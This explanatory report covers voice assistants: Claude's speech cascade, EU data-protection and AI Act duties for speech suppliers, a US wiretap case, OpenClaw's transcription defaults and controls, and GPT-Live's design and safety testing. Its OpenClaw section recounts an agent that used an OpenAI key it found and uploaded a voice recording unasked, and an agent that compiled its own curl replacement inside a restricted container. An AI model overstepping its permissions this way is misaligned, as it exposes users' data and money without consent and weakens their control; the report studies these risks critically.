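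The transcription service sometimes receives more than audio. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, dictation automatically adds the names of the user's current project and code branch as hints, according to Anthropic's *Voice dictation*. These hints could reveal the name of an unannounced product to whoever runs the transcription.

Claude Code can send a dictated prompt automatically, but only if the transcript has at least three words, so that an accidental tap doesn't submit a stray word. This minimum wouldn't stop longer invented phrases, such as Whisper's "Thank you for watching". Anthropic hasn't said whether its transcription service also invents phrases.

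### New models behind the same voice

On 23 July 2026, Anthropic made Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet available in voice mode alongside Haiku, its fastest and cheapest line. Paying users can switch between them during a conversation, while free users get only Haiku. Voice mode starts with whichever model the user last chose in text chat and moves automatically to the latest generation of that line.

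The Next Web's *Claude’s new voice mode isn’t chasing natural. It’s chasing your to-do list* reports that Anthropic left the underlying voice technology unchanged when it updated Claude's voice mode. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic оновлює голосовий режим Клода*, adds that the company didn't say what that technology was. Any Claude model can read a transcript and write a reply, so the speech components on either side of the model don't have to change when the model does.

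The same property may explain a disagreement about which model voice mode used before the July update. Anthropic says it ran only on Haiku until then, but The Decoder reported at the 2025 launch that it ran on Claude Sonnet 4. If both are right, Anthropic had already changed the model once without most users noticing.

A general model with native audio would be harder to upgrade in this way, because each new version would need its own training on sound. That training could harm the model's other abilities, a risk that Kong and colleagues studied. With a cascade, people who speak to Claude benefit from improvements in its reasoning as soon as Anthropic adds the new model to the menu. They can also switch between typing and speaking in one conversation, because Claude receives both as text.

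The parts still have to work one after another. The wait before Claude starts to speak is roughly:

```
wait = noticing that the user has finished
     + completing the transcript
     + writing the first words of the reply
     + starting the speech
```

With invented but realistic figures of 0.7, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3 seconds, the wait is 1.8 seconds. The 0.6 seconds is the time the model takes to begin its reply. If a more capable model takes 2 seconds, the wait rises to 3.2 seconds, and faster speech systems cannot shorten the model's part of it. Anthropic originally chose Haiku for its speed, and now uses the fastest version of whichever model the user has selected. Connected tools can add more delay.

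Claude Fable, the most capable line, is still not available in voice mode, and Anthropic gives no reason. Speed alone doesn't seem to explain it, because Anthropic rates both Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 as "moderate". Fable costs twice as much per token, which may matter more in a feature where people tend to talk at length.

Changing the general model cannot fix problems in the other parts of voice mode. The July update did not improve how Claude handles interruptions, and Claude still takes turns listening and speaking, whereas OpenAI's GPT-Live can do both at the same time.

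### Who answers for the data in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) assigns duties by role. A *controller* decides why and how to use personal data, and a *processor* handles the data on the controller's behalf. When an employer in Munich gives its staff Claude for Work, the employer is normally the controller, Anthropic is its processor, and ElevenLabs is a sub-processor.

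Under Article 28, a processor may not bring in another company without the controller's written authorisation, which can be general or can name a specific supplier. If the authorisation is general, the processor must tell the controller about any planned addition or replacement so that the controller can object. The processor must also bind the new supplier by contract to the same data protection obligations it has accepted. If the supplier fails to meet them, the original processor remains fully liable to the controller.

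This rule requires announcements like Anthropic's notice about ElevenLabs. Anthropic's *Where are your servers located* says that data is stored in the United States and that customers can subscribe to a news feed for updates on where the company and its sub-processors operate. Business customers need these updates because they have to assess the suppliers before their employees start using voice mode.

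The text-to-speech supplier deserves as much attention as the transcription supplier, although it never receives the user's voice. If an employee asks Claude to summarise the morning's email, the supplier's software must receive the whole summary, including any names, prices or medical details, to read it aloud. That text leaves Anthropic unless the software runs on Anthropic's own servers.

The documents don't name the transcription company. If Anthropic uses a "contracted speech-to-text subprocessor" for business customers in Europe, Article 28 entitles those customers to know about it. The July list has no entry with that description. The supplier may be one of the cloud companies, may have joined after July, or may appear in contracts that aren't public. Customers can ask Anthropic directly, ideally before their staff dictate anything confidential.

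Consumers who talk to Claude have no right to approve or object to Anthropic's suppliers. That right belongs to controllers, and Anthropic is the controller for its consumer apps because it decides how they use personal data. A speech company working for Anthropic is a processor, so Article 28 still requires Anthropic to have a contract with it and sufficient guarantees that it will protect the data.

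Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require a controller to tell people who receives their data, but allow it to name only categories of recipient, such as "speech technology providers". Article 15 gives people the right to access their data. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in January 2023, in a case about the Austrian postal service, that someone using this right can demand the recipients' actual identities, unless the controller cannot identify them or the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. The GDPR's definition of a recipient is broad enough to include a processor. A European user of voice mode could therefore ask Anthropic which company transcribed their speech, even though no public page names it.

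All of this assumes that someone chose the supplier beforehand and could have told others about it. If an agent finds and uses a transcription service that no developer planned for, it may send the data there before anyone can object.

### When the EU AI Act covers a component

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems mainly according to their use. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a *high-risk* system and any company that supplies parts of it must specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The rule covers tools, services and components as well as complete AI systems, so a transcription service can fall within it.

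The Act classifies AI as high-risk only if it is used as a safety component in certain regulated products or for one of a list of sensitive purposes, such as recruitment, exam grading, credit scoring and handling emergency calls. A general voice assistant doesn't fall into this category merely because it handles speech, and asking Claude to move a meeting isn't a high-risk use.

Suppose a recruitment company builds a system for interviewing job applicants from a transcription service and a general model, which scores each applicant's answers. The system is high-risk under the EU AI Act because it evaluates candidates. If the transcription service makes far more mistakes with some accents, applicants with those accents could get lower scores for words they never said. The recruitment company has to manage that risk, but it can't do so properly without error rates for different groups of speakers,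 notice of model updates, and some way to test the service. Article 25(4) of the Act gives it a legal basis to obtain such help from the supplier.

Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission gives a model trained only to transcribe speech as an example of one that is not general-purpose, even if its training used a very large amount of computation. A company that builds its interview system on a freely downloadable transcription model may therefore have to do all the testing itself.

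Recognising emotions from someone's voice can also put a system in the high-risk category. The Act defines emotion recognition as using *biometric data*, which comes from a person's physical or behavioural characteristics. A model that infers anger from the words of a plain transcript doesn't use such data, but a specialist model that labels a caller "angry" because of how they sounded does. The emotion tags that improved decisions in VoxParity could therefore bring a voice product under stricter rules, and the Act prohibits most emotion recognition at work and in schools.

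Under the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024, most of the high-risk rules, including Article 25, would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems until, at the latest, 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Companies should check the amended text before relying on any of these dates.

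A consumer voice assistant comes under a lighter rule, Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system unless that is obvious. Someone who opens the Claude app and taps the voice button already knows. Article 50 doesn't entitle them to the names of the companies that supply the speech.

### Whether a supplier can be an eavesdropper

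Under American wiretap law, it matters whether an outsider listened to a conversation. A company that supplies software for a call may or may not count as an outsider.

*Ambriz v. Google*, a case in federal court in San Francisco, tests this for call centres. The plaintiffs had phoned customer service at companies such as Verizon and Hulu. They say Google's call-centre AI monitored and transcribed the conversations and suggested replies to the human agents, and that nobody told them Google was involved. They sued under the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a 1967 law that allows damages of $5,000 per violation.

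Under that law, a participant in a conversation cannot be its eavesdropper. Verizon was a participant, and it had chosen to use Google's software. The dispute is about whether Google was an extension of Verizon or a separate listener, and California's federal judges have used two different tests:

- Some judges ask what the supplier *does* with the conversation. If it only records and processes the call for its customer, it resembles a tape recorder that the customer owns, and there is no eavesdropper.
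- Others ask what the supplier is *capable* of doing. If it could use the conversation for its own purposes, such as improving its products, it counts as a third party whether or not it has done so.

On 10 February 2025, Judge Rita Lin adopted the second test and refused to dismiss the case. The plaintiffs had alleged that Google was able to use the calls to improve its AI models, and she found that allegation sufficient at this stage, even though Google argued that its terms restricted such use. She decided only that the lawsuit could continue, not that Google had broken the law, and her ruling doesn't bind other judges.

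The capability test is hard for suppliers to meet because a promise may not be enough. A transcription company could defend itself under the first test by showing that it deleted every recording, but under the capability test a court might ask whether the company could have kept them. A stronger defence would be a technical arrangement that made other uses impossible, such as running the supplier's model on the customer's servers and having it send nothing back.

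*Ambriz* concerns calls between people, so its reasoning doesn't automatically apply to a voice assistant. Claude users know they are talking to Anthropic's software, and Anthropic would have a good argument that it is a participant in the conversation. An outside transcription company would be in a position closer to Google's. Anthropic's statement that it doesn't train on voices wouldn't settle the matter, because it describes Anthropic's conduct and not what a supplier is able to do.

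Consent could still defeat such a claim. It is much harder to argue that an outside company listened in secret if the user agreed to terms stating that outside companies process the audio. Two pages contradict each other about whether audio leaves Anthropic, which weakens that defence.

The user's consent also doesn't cover everyone in the room. Hands-free mode listens continuously, and Anthropic advises using it where the app can detect only one voice, because other speakers make it less reliable. Someone who walks into the kitchen during a conversation with Claude may have their words transcribed without having agreed to any terms. California separately prohibits recording confidential conversations without the consent of everyone involved. Whether that rule applied would depend on the circumstances, including whether the visitor could reasonably have expected that nobody was recording.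 The GDPR generally exempts private individuals who use an assistant at home, but not the company that processes the visitor's voice.

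## How an OpenClaw prototype found its own transcription service

An early version of OpenClaw chose its own transcription company, whereas Anthropic chose the speech companies behind Claude's voice mode in advance. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp, and works with whichever general model the user prefers. Its creator, the software developer Peter Steinberger, sent the prototype a voice message even though he hadn't built support for audio. The agent sent the recording to OpenAI, got a transcript back and answered him.

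### A voice message in Marrakesh

Steinberger told the story to the podcaster Lex Fridman in an episode dated 12 February 2026 (Lex Fridman Podcast, *OpenClaw*, 2026). According to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, he built the prototype, a small program connecting WhatsApp to Claude Code, in about an hour in November. For each incoming message, the program started Claude Code with the message as its prompt and sent the resulting text back to WhatsApp. Claude Code could use the computer's files and programs, including command-line tools from Steinberger's earlier projects. He spent a few more hours adding support for images and then left for a birthday trip to Marrakesh.

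He used the agent there to translate things and find places. At one point he was in a hurry and recorded a question about a restaurant instead of typing it. A typing indicator appeared, which puzzled him, and then an answer arrived. He asked the agent how it had done this, and it listed its steps. A simplified reconstruction of the commands could look like this:

```
file message                     → Opus audio
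ffmpeg -i message message.wav    → a copy in a common format
which whisper                    → not installed
env                              → a list that includes OPENAI_API_KEY
curl [OpenAI's transcription service]
     --header "Authorization: Bearer $OPENAI_API_KEY"
     --form file=@message.wav    → the text of the message
```

The file had no extension, so the agent read its first bytes and found that it was in Opus, an audio format. FFmpeg converts media files, and curl sends requests over the internet. An *API key* is a secret string that lets a program use a paid service and identifies the account to charge. In another interview, transcribed in OpenClaw Tutorials' *OpenClaw Interview (English transcript, verbatim)*, Steinberger said that the answer arrived about ten seconds after the typing indicator.

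Steinberger's own account places the incident in November 2025 or soon afterwards, though secondary accounts give different dates. Willison (2026) traced the project's public history to a first version, named Warelay, on 24 November. A day later, OpenClaw's *Audio / Voice Notes* (2025) already described an optional transcription setting. Steinberger either sent the message before then or hadn't turned the setting on.

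The steps come from the agent's own explanation, which Steinberger has retold in at least three interviews with the same order of events. He also says the agent avoided using a local copy of Whisper because the download would have taken minutes, but it is unclear whether the agent gave that reason or he inferred it. The prototype restarted Claude Code for every message, and he doesn't say whether it restored the earlier conversation. If it didn't, the model would have had to guess what it had done. The detail in its answer suggests that it could still see the commands it had run, but confirming that it left nothing out would require a log.

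### What the voice message gave permission for

Someone who sends a voice message wants the recipient to find out what it says. That purpose covers the first three steps well, and all of them took place on Steinberger's computer. The last two are harder to justify from the message alone:

| Step | Did the recording or the key leave the computer? | Could Steinberger reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the file | No | Nothing to reverse |
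| Convert it | No | Yes, by deleting the copy |
| Look for Whisper | No | Nothing to reverse |
| Find the key | The key, if the agent displayed it | Yes, by replacing the key |
| Send the recording | Both, to OpenAI | No |

In the reconstruction, the fourth step uses the command `env`, which prints the value of every environment variable, so the key would have become part of the model's input and reached Anthropic. An agent can avoid this by checking only that the key's variable exists and letting the computer insert the value into the request. Steinberger doesn't say which happened.

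In the fifth step, the agent sent the recording to OpenAI without knowing what it contained. Claude can't process sound, so the agent couldn't check whether the file held a question about a restaurant, a medical result or a friend's secret before sending it. A person could have listened first. The agent could have written back, "This is an audio file and Whisper isn't installed. Should I send it to OpenAI?" Steinberger would only have had to send a short reply.

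Steinberger had not agreed to this upload, although he almost certainly would have. According to the Fridman interview, he recorded the message himself, so the main voice was his own. In an earlier experiment, he had given OpenAI's GPT-4.1 far more private material, his WhatsApp messages, and asked what made a friendship meaningful. Any friends audible in the background of the recording had not agreed to the upload either. Wallstreetcn's *The Father of OpenClaw* (2026), a translation of another interview, first attributes the message to "someone" and later to Steinberger. If a friend sent it, Steinberger's willingness to share his own voice would not amount to the friend's consent.

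The tiny charge went to the account behind the key, presumably Steinberger's. At GPT Transcribe's current price of 27 cents an hour, transcribing a 20-second message costs 0.15 cents.

The WhatsApp chat would show a voice message and an answer, but no sign that OpenAI had been involved. Claude Code's session probably contained the commands and their results, because the model needed each result to choose its next step. OpenAI would have had a record of a request made with the key. Steinberger learned about the upload only because he had written the program and so noticed that the reply should have been impossible. Most users would have assumed that voice messages were a normal feature.

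### The argument over the key

Steinberger's prototype had access to the OpenAI key and so could use it. Critics of the story say that it lacked authorisation, meaning that no one entitled to decide had allowed that use.

Steinberger answered them in an interview that OpenAI published in late February 2026. According to his account in Wallstreetcn, people who hear the story often object that the agent used his key without permission. Stellar Moments' *Peter Steinberger* (2026) quotes his reply: "I put the key in the environment exactly for that reason." He added that the bot worked in the same environment and should of course have access. OpenAI was not a neutral host, because it had received the recording and had hired Steinberger, who announced the move on 15 February, according to Fortune (2026).

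His reply is strong for his own case. He owned the computer, paid for the account, and had deliberately put the key where the agent's programs could use it. An owner can give an assistant broad authority in advance, without listing every task. Similarly, someone who gives an employee a company credit card for errands would have little reason to object to a small purchase.

Steinberger also compares the agent to an ordinary script that needs an OpenAI key, but this comparison is weaker. A developer can read a script to see which service it will call and what data it will send. A general model might use the same key for any purpose that arises. Steinberger was surprised because he had authorised the agent to use the key but had never considered whether it should send recordings to anyone.

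An *environment variable*, where he stored the key, has only a name and a value. It doesn't record who owns the key, what it is for or which data may be sent with it. Suppose an employee runs the same agent on a work laptop. The key belongs to the employer, who bought it to test a product, and the audio file is a call with a client. Nothing in the variable would distinguish this case from Steinberger's, so the agent could run the same five commands. This would spend the employer's money on an unapproved purpose and send the client's voice to a supplier that nobody had assessed, which could also breach data protection law.

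His defence therefore depends on the owner understanding what the environment contains, and many users don't. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Fortune (2026) that people could give OpenClaw more authority than they realise. Steinberger seems to have shared this concern. He told friends who asked for the tool not to use it because they didn't yet understand its risks.

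The flyingpenguin security blog post *OpenClaw Creator Makes Strong Case Against OpenClaw* is harsher and objects to the whole design. It describes OpenClaw as having a single trust domain, meaning that everything the agent can reach shares the same level of trust, and calls for a separate credential store for each channel. The post doesn't discuss the voice message, but if the WhatsApp channel had had its own store with no OpenAI key in it, the agent would have had to install Whisper, ask, or give up.

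### From improvisation to a default setting

OpenClaw soon gained built-in support for voice messages. The November 2025 version ran a transcription program only if the user had named one in the settings. The example in the documentation used OpenAI's hosted Whisper and needed the user's own API key, but any program that printed text would work. Clawdbot's *Audio / Voice Notes* (2025) describes the same arrangement with the words "you opt in". The page is dated 5 December but now carries a name the project adopted in January.

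By 17 January 2026, users had to opt *out*. According to OpenClaw's *Audio / Voice Notes* (2026), the software looked for a way to transcribe audio automatically unless the user had chosen one or turned the search off. It has since changed the order of that search:

| Documentation | Order in which OpenClaw looks for a transcriber |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Only the program that the user named |
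| January 2026 | Programs on the computer, Google's Gemini command-line tool, companies for which it has a key |
| May 2026 | The general model in use, if its provider supports audio; then as in January |
| October 2026 | The general model in use, if its provider supports audio; companies for which it has a key; programs on the computer |

The May version of OpenClaw's *Audio and voice notes* put a local program before any company's service. The October version reverses this: "a configured API key always wins over a local binary". If several companies' keys are available, the order is Groq, OpenAI, xAI, Deepgram, Google, SenseAudio, ElevenLabs and Mistral.

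Suppose a user gets replies from Claude, has Whisper installed, and once added a Groq key to try a cheap text model. Voice messages stayed on the computer under the May rules but go to Groq under the October rules, although the user has changed nothing and may never have thought of Groq as a transcription company. The default follows Steinberger's argument about the key, treating a key supplied for any purpose as permission to send recordings to the company that issued it.

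A user can replace this default with an explicit choice. The following settings, shortened from the documentation, name the company, the model, the credential and the purpose:

```
models: [{
  provider: "openai",
  model: "gpt-4o-transcribe",
  profile: "openai:audio",
  capabilities: ["audio"]
}]
```

The `profile` line selects a key the user has created for audio, so transcription can be billed to a different key from ordinary replies. These lines supply most of what the environment variable in Marrakesh lacked. A user who wants recordings to stay on the computer can list a local program such as Whisper instead. OpenClaw also has a command that shows which transcriber it would choose, without sending any audio.

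The October version also limits one kind of improvisation. With automatic selection, once one company's service has attempted a transcription, OpenClaw doesn't send the recording to another company if the upload fails. If the user has written a list of transcribers, OpenClaw still tries them in order, but the user has chosen every company on the list.

Group chats raise the question of consent again. An owner can set the agent to respond in a group only when someone mentions it by name. A voice note has no text to search, so OpenClaw transcribes it before checking for the name. By default, a friend's voice note can therefore go to a transcription company even if it was meant only for the rest of the group. The owner can turn this off for particular Telegram groups, or block transcription in all group chats with a rule included in the May documentation, but the friend has no setting to prevent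 it.

Turning off automatic transcription doesn't necessarily stop an agent from finding its own transcription service, as the prototype did in Marrakesh. The setting controls OpenClaw's own feature, but an agent that can run any command could still find the audio file and an API key, then use curl to send the audio to an outside service. To prevent that, the owner has to restrict which commands the agent can run.

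### What four controls would have changed

| Control | Effect on the upload in Marrakesh | What it would have added |
|---|---|---|
| Asking before each call | Delayed it until Steinberger answered | Consent before the recording left |
| List of approved commands | Blocked it only if curl was not on the list | A decision made in advance |
| Spending limit | None | A cap on repeated use |
| Log | None | Evidence other than the agent's explanation |

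OpenClaw now has five modes for running commands. `deny` blocks all commands, and `full` runs them all without asking. `allowlist` runs only approved commands, and `ask` requests permission for anything not on the list. `auto` sends unlisted commands to an automatic reviewer before asking a person. Steinberger's prototype must have been close to `full`, because it ran several programs while he was out in the city with only a phone.

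A rule requiring approval for every step would have sent Steinberger up to five questions about one voice message, four of them about harmless or reversible steps. People who receive many such questions soon start to approve them without reading, so he could easily have approved the fifth, which mattered, in the same way. That question would also have needed plain wording, such as "Send this recording to OpenAI and charge your account?", because a curl command is hard to read on a phone, even for a developer. A better design would ask only the first time a file is about to go to a particular company and then remember the answer, so Steinberger would have had to answer only once, in Marrakesh.

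OpenClaw's example entry for a list of approved commands is a pattern that matches the location of a search program, `rg`. A similar entry for curl would approve the program regardless of what it sent or where. An agent that looks up restaurants has good reasons to use curl, so curl might well be on the list, and the upload would then still have gone ahead.

Leaving curl off the list may not be enough either. Steinberger later moved his agent into a *container*, a closed-off environment that held almost no programs. Stellar Moments recounts that the agent had no curl there, so it wrote a crude replacement in C. A list that blocks curl but allows a compiler, which a programming agent often needs, would not have prevented this. A limit on network connections would be harder to get around, because it applies to whatever program makes the connection. But if it allowed connections to OpenAI for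 text, it would also let recordings through, unless the rule covered the type of data or the key worked only for text.

No reasonable spending limit would have stopped the upload, because at 0.15 cents a message, $5 a month would pay for more than 3,300 voice messages like this one. Limits are useful when a bot keeps repeating an action. Steinberger once put his bot in a public Discord chat, shut it down and went to sleep. The computer restarted it automatically within seconds, and he woke to find that it had answered more than 800 messages. He read them all and found nothing malicious, but a limit could have stopped the bot while he slept.

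OpenClaw now lists transcription among the features that can spend money through a user's API keys. According to OpenClaw's *API usage and costs*, the `/status` command shows the estimated cost of the last reply when the model uses a paid key. This helps a user notice an expensive habit, but only after the money has been spent.

A log would have settled most of the open questions about the incident, including where the agent found the key, whether it displayed the value, what it tried before curl and whether it deleted the converted copy. The chat history that Steinberger read after the night on Discord contains the agent's replies, which may leave out the commands it ran. A useful log entry for the upload would include the time, the destination, the file, the name of the key (but never its value) and the rule or person that approved the upload. It should also include the transcript, because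 a transcription error could explain a wrong answer.

OpenClaw's verbose mode records when transcription runs and when the transcript replaces the original message. For each approved command, OpenClaw also stores when it last ran and the exact text of that run. This record can show that an old approval is still active, but if each use overwrites the one before, it can't show that curl contacted OpenAI last month and an unknown server yesterday.

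flyingpenguin asks for append-only logs, to which a program can add entries but whose existing entries it cannot change. That matters more for OpenClaw than for most software. Its agent can modify its own source code, so it might also be able to change an ordinary log, whether by mistake or because of hostile instructions, which any tool's output can carry.

Logs and transcripts contain private conversations, so they need their own access rules. According to OpenClaw's *Release notes*, a September 2026 version let people who share an installation connect their own model accounts, which makes it clearer who pays. The notes also warn that, unless the owner restricts access, agents with the relevant tools can now read and search other agents' conversations, including other users' transcripts. In a shared household or office, a voice message to one person's agent could therefore appear in an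 answer to someone else.

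## How GPT-Live reverses the arrangement

HuggingGPT, Claude's voice mode and the OpenClaw prototype all put a text-based general model in charge and left sound to other systems. GPT-Live, which OpenAI released for ChatGPT in July 2026, instead uses a voice model to process the user's speech and run the conversation. The voice model calls a stronger general model when a question needs a web search or difficult reasoning.

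### Three generations of ChatGPT's voice

ChatGPT's first voice feature, from 2023, was a three-stage cascade, like Claude's voice mode today. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes that first feature's responses as "slow and stilted".

Advanced Voice Mode followed in 2024. It used a single model that took in and produced sound, which made it faster and preserved tone, but it still had to wait for its turn. A small separate model, the *turn detector*, decided when the user had finished. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that guessing too early cuts the user off, while guessing too late makes the reply feel slow. The detector relied on silence, so a short pause or a background noise could cause an interruption.

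The first two delays below are averages that OpenAI published in May 2024, when it announced GPT-4o, the model behind Advanced Voice Mode. The last is Uberti and Malkani's looser description:

| Generation | Models that handle a conversation | When the system can speak | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original voice mode, 2023 | Three in a row | After the user's turn | 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5, 5.4 with GPT-4 |
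| Advanced Voice Mode, 2024 | One speech-to-speech model | After the user's turn | 0.32 seconds |
| GPT-Live, 2026 | A voice model that can call a general model | At any time | Under a second |

Advanced Voice Mode was quick, but its knowledge and reasoning fell behind. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's voice mode just got a major upgrade* reported that paid voice sessions still began with GPT-4o when text chat already offered GPT-5.1. Willison (2026) had mostly stopped using voice for brainstorming because the model was so old and weak. GPT-Live uses one model for conversation and another for harder reasoning, so its reasoning can improve without new audio training.

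OpenAI will remove Advanced Voice Mode and Standard, the remaining turn-by-turn cascade, from ChatGPT Voice on 11 December 2026. According to ChatGPT's release notes (*ChatGPT — 更新紀錄*), almost everyone who talks to ChatGPT already uses GPT-Live. Advanced Voice Mode will still power live video and screen sharing, which GPT-Live doesn't support.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user taps the voice button and says, "When's the last train to Newark on Friday? Actually, make that Saturday."

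When a conversation starts, before the user has asked anything, OpenAI's server opens a session with a *frontier model*, one of the company's most capable general models, and has it process the existing context. The session stays open until the conversation ends, so later requests can reuse the context the model has already processed.

Meanwhile, sound flows continuously between the user's device and the voice model. The voice model is *full-duplex*, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. Many times a second, it chooses whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call for help. There is no separate turn detector, so the pause after "Friday" doesn't automatically end the user's turn. The voice model can still misjudge when to speak. A preview version interrupted Willison to laugh at remarks that weren't jokes.

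Train times require a search, so the voice model delegates the question. The request travels on a separate path from the sound:

```
live path:        user's speech → voice model → spoken reply
delegated path:   voice model → general model → search and other tools
                  voice model ← answer
```

The delegated path is *asynchronous*, meaning the voice model doesn't wait for the answer. If a timetable website is slow to return a train time, the voice model can say that it is searching, or discuss something else, and give the result when it comes back. In Claude's voice mode, by contrast, a slower general model means a longer silence.

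A voice model can fill only a short wait with small talk, so OpenAI's engineers also made the delegated work faster. They adjusted how much the general model reasons, how long its answers can be and how many rounds of tool calls it makes. Less reasoning can make an answer less reliable, and developers are under more pressure to accept that in a spoken conversation than in a text chat.

Long conversations create another problem because the voice model can hold only a limited amount of context. As a conversation nears that limit, the system shortens the history and loads it into a second copy of the voice model while the first copy keeps talking, then switches over when the second copy is ready. The user hears no gap, but the shortened history may leave out details from early in the call.

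### Which general model it calls now

At launch, GPT-Live called GPT-5.5. Since 9 September 2026, ChatGPT Voice has been able to call GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, and users choose the model with the same controls as in text chat. On 7 October, OpenAI moved text chat to GPT-6 Sol for most paying users and GPT-6 Luna for the rest, with Astra available through the Pro reasoning option. If Voice still follows those controls, it now calls GPT-6 Sol for most paying users, but the release notes don't mention a new model for Voice after September. The newer GPT-6.2 models are available only in ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's products for longer tasks and programming.

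The voice model has changed too. GPT-Live-1.1 and a smaller version called Quip replaced the original pair in ChatGPT on 15 October. Users may not notice either kind of change, because the voice and the app stay the same.

Developers have more choice. They can connect the voice model to any general model, including one from another company, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), published on 10 September. OpenAI suggests the cheaper Luna for scheduling and Astra for difficult complaints. GPT-Live-1.1 became available to developers on 19 November, according to 自由時報's *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026).

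The September voice model costs 5 cents a minute, or $3 an hour, and developers pay separately for the general model and its tools. The dedicated services compared earlier charge 10 to 30 cents an hour for transcription alone, but a developer who chose one of those would also have to pay for synthetic speech and build the turn-taking.

In the developer version, the application carries messages between the two models. OpenAI's sample code connects GPT-Live-1 to Codex. It sends Codex the conversation as text, asks for two short sentences suitable for speech, and passes the answer back in a message like this:

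```
{
  type: "session.commentary.append",
  delegation_id: "d7",
  content: "The last train to Newark on Saturday leaves at 11:42 p.m."
}
```

The identifier matches the answer to the request, as in an ordinary tool call. The sample also gives Codex read-only access to a folder of code. That is a sensible default for a spoken interface, because a misheard question can produce a wrong answer but can't damage the files.

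The voice model's knowledge ends in July 2025, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1*. The model therefore has to recognise when a question needs newer information. If it answers from memory instead, the quality of the general model makes no difference.

### Why transcripts survive

GPT-Live processes the user's speech without a transcript, but much of ChatGPT still needs one. The chat window displays a conversation as separate messages, and parts of the analytics and safety systems also take messages as input. OpenAI's server therefore has to divide continuous, sometimes overlapping speech into messages.

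According to Uberti and Malkani, the server uses partial transcripts and timing to work out who has the floor. The newest message is provisional, so its words, timing and speaker can change as more sound arrives. Once one person has held the floor for long enough, the server makes the message final.

In the train example, the voice model might say "mm-hmm" after "Friday". The server would ideally ignore this and keep the user's request as one message. Finalising the message too early would leave the history with a complete request for the wrong day, followed by a fragment. Waiting too long would delay the text and any feature that depends on it.

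OpenAI deals with this by keeping two versions of the transcript. The chat window shows a speculative version that the server can still revise, while the analytics system waits for the final one. Uberti and Malkani call the final version an authoritative record of what was said. But OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT Voice*, warns that transcripts are not verbatim and may differ from the conversation when people talk over each other, there is background noise or the exchange moves quickly. The final version is therefore authoritative only in the sense that the other systems treat it as settled.

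OpenAI also stores the audio for 30 days, so a disputed transcript can be checked against it. Anthropic says nobody keeps the audio from Claude's dictation.

Safety checks can't always wait for a final transcript, because by then the user may already have heard a harmful sentence. In InfoQ's *OpenAI Details GPT-Live’s Architecture for Continuous Stateful Voice Interaction*, Uberti says the team had to rethink how to supply voice data to the safety systems. These systems now check what the user and the model say as the conversation unfolds, and can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken warning or end the call. An early check has less context, so it may stop a harmless sentence that a later one would have allowed.

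### OpenAI's safety reasoning

The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the July launch, includes tests of the two connected models both separately and together.

OpenAI assessed the voice models alone for dangerous capabilities. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that could speed up its own development. An internal advisory group concluded that neither voice model could plausibly reach the "High" level in any of these areas "when operating without delegation". OpenAI ran no tests for self-improvement because the voice models were less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several intelligence tests.

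For delegated work, OpenAI relies on *inherited safeguards*. If a user asks for help with a dangerous experiment and the voice model passes the question to the general model, the general model's training and protections apply to the answer. The voice models can't run code and have few tools of their own. OpenAI promised to reassess its cybersecurity safeguards before giving them more.

This reasoning is strong for its main purpose. The voice model is less capable than the general model, so detailed help with a weapon would almost certainly have to come from the general model, which OpenAI has tested and protected separately. The reasoning is weaker when applied to the two models together, because a protection that works on typed requests may not work as well on requests another model has rewritten.

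OpenAI did test ordinary harmful content with delegation switched on, as in ChatGPT. It used real recordings from users who had agreed to share them, and synthetic speech written to cover difficult cases. Higher scores are safer:

| Category | Real recordings, Advanced Voice Mode | Real recordings, GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic speech, Advanced Voice Mode | Synthetic speech, GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
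| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

GPT-Live-1 did much better on illicit behaviour, but the comparison favours it. OpenAI built the tests around cases that Advanced Voice Mode had handled poorly, so a different model would probably have scored higher even if it were no safer overall. On real recordings, the score for emotional reliance fell. The fall is not statistically significant, but it deserves attention because the synthetic test showed a large improvement in the same category. OpenAI says that real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and their failures can be subtler.

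The tests also provide little evidence about mishearing. For the real recordings, OpenAI transcribed the audio, generated a response and graded it. If the model received the transcript instead of the recording, this did not test its hearing at all. The synthetic test used generated speech, which is usually clearer than a call from a busy street. Human testers tried distorted audio and childlike voices, with the product's outer safeguards switched off, but the system card gives no scores for this work.

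Before launch, OpenAI also sent a share of real ChatGPT voice traffic to GPT-Live and threw away the output. This *silent test* revealed faults that artificial traffic had missed, such as slow connections between processors in some regions. It couldn't show how people would respond to GPT-Live, since users still heard only Advanced Voice Mode. It also ran without users' credentials, so it couldn't show what delegated actions would do in their accounts.

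### What the general model can't protect against

Inherited safeguards apply to the request that the general model receives and the answer it returns. The voice model can introduce errors before and after that, and can also skip the general model entirely:

| What the voice model does | Would the general model's safeguards help? | What would reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without delegating | No | The audio and a list of delegated requests |
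| Mishears the request | Only if the result looks dangerous or odd | The audio and the text of the request |
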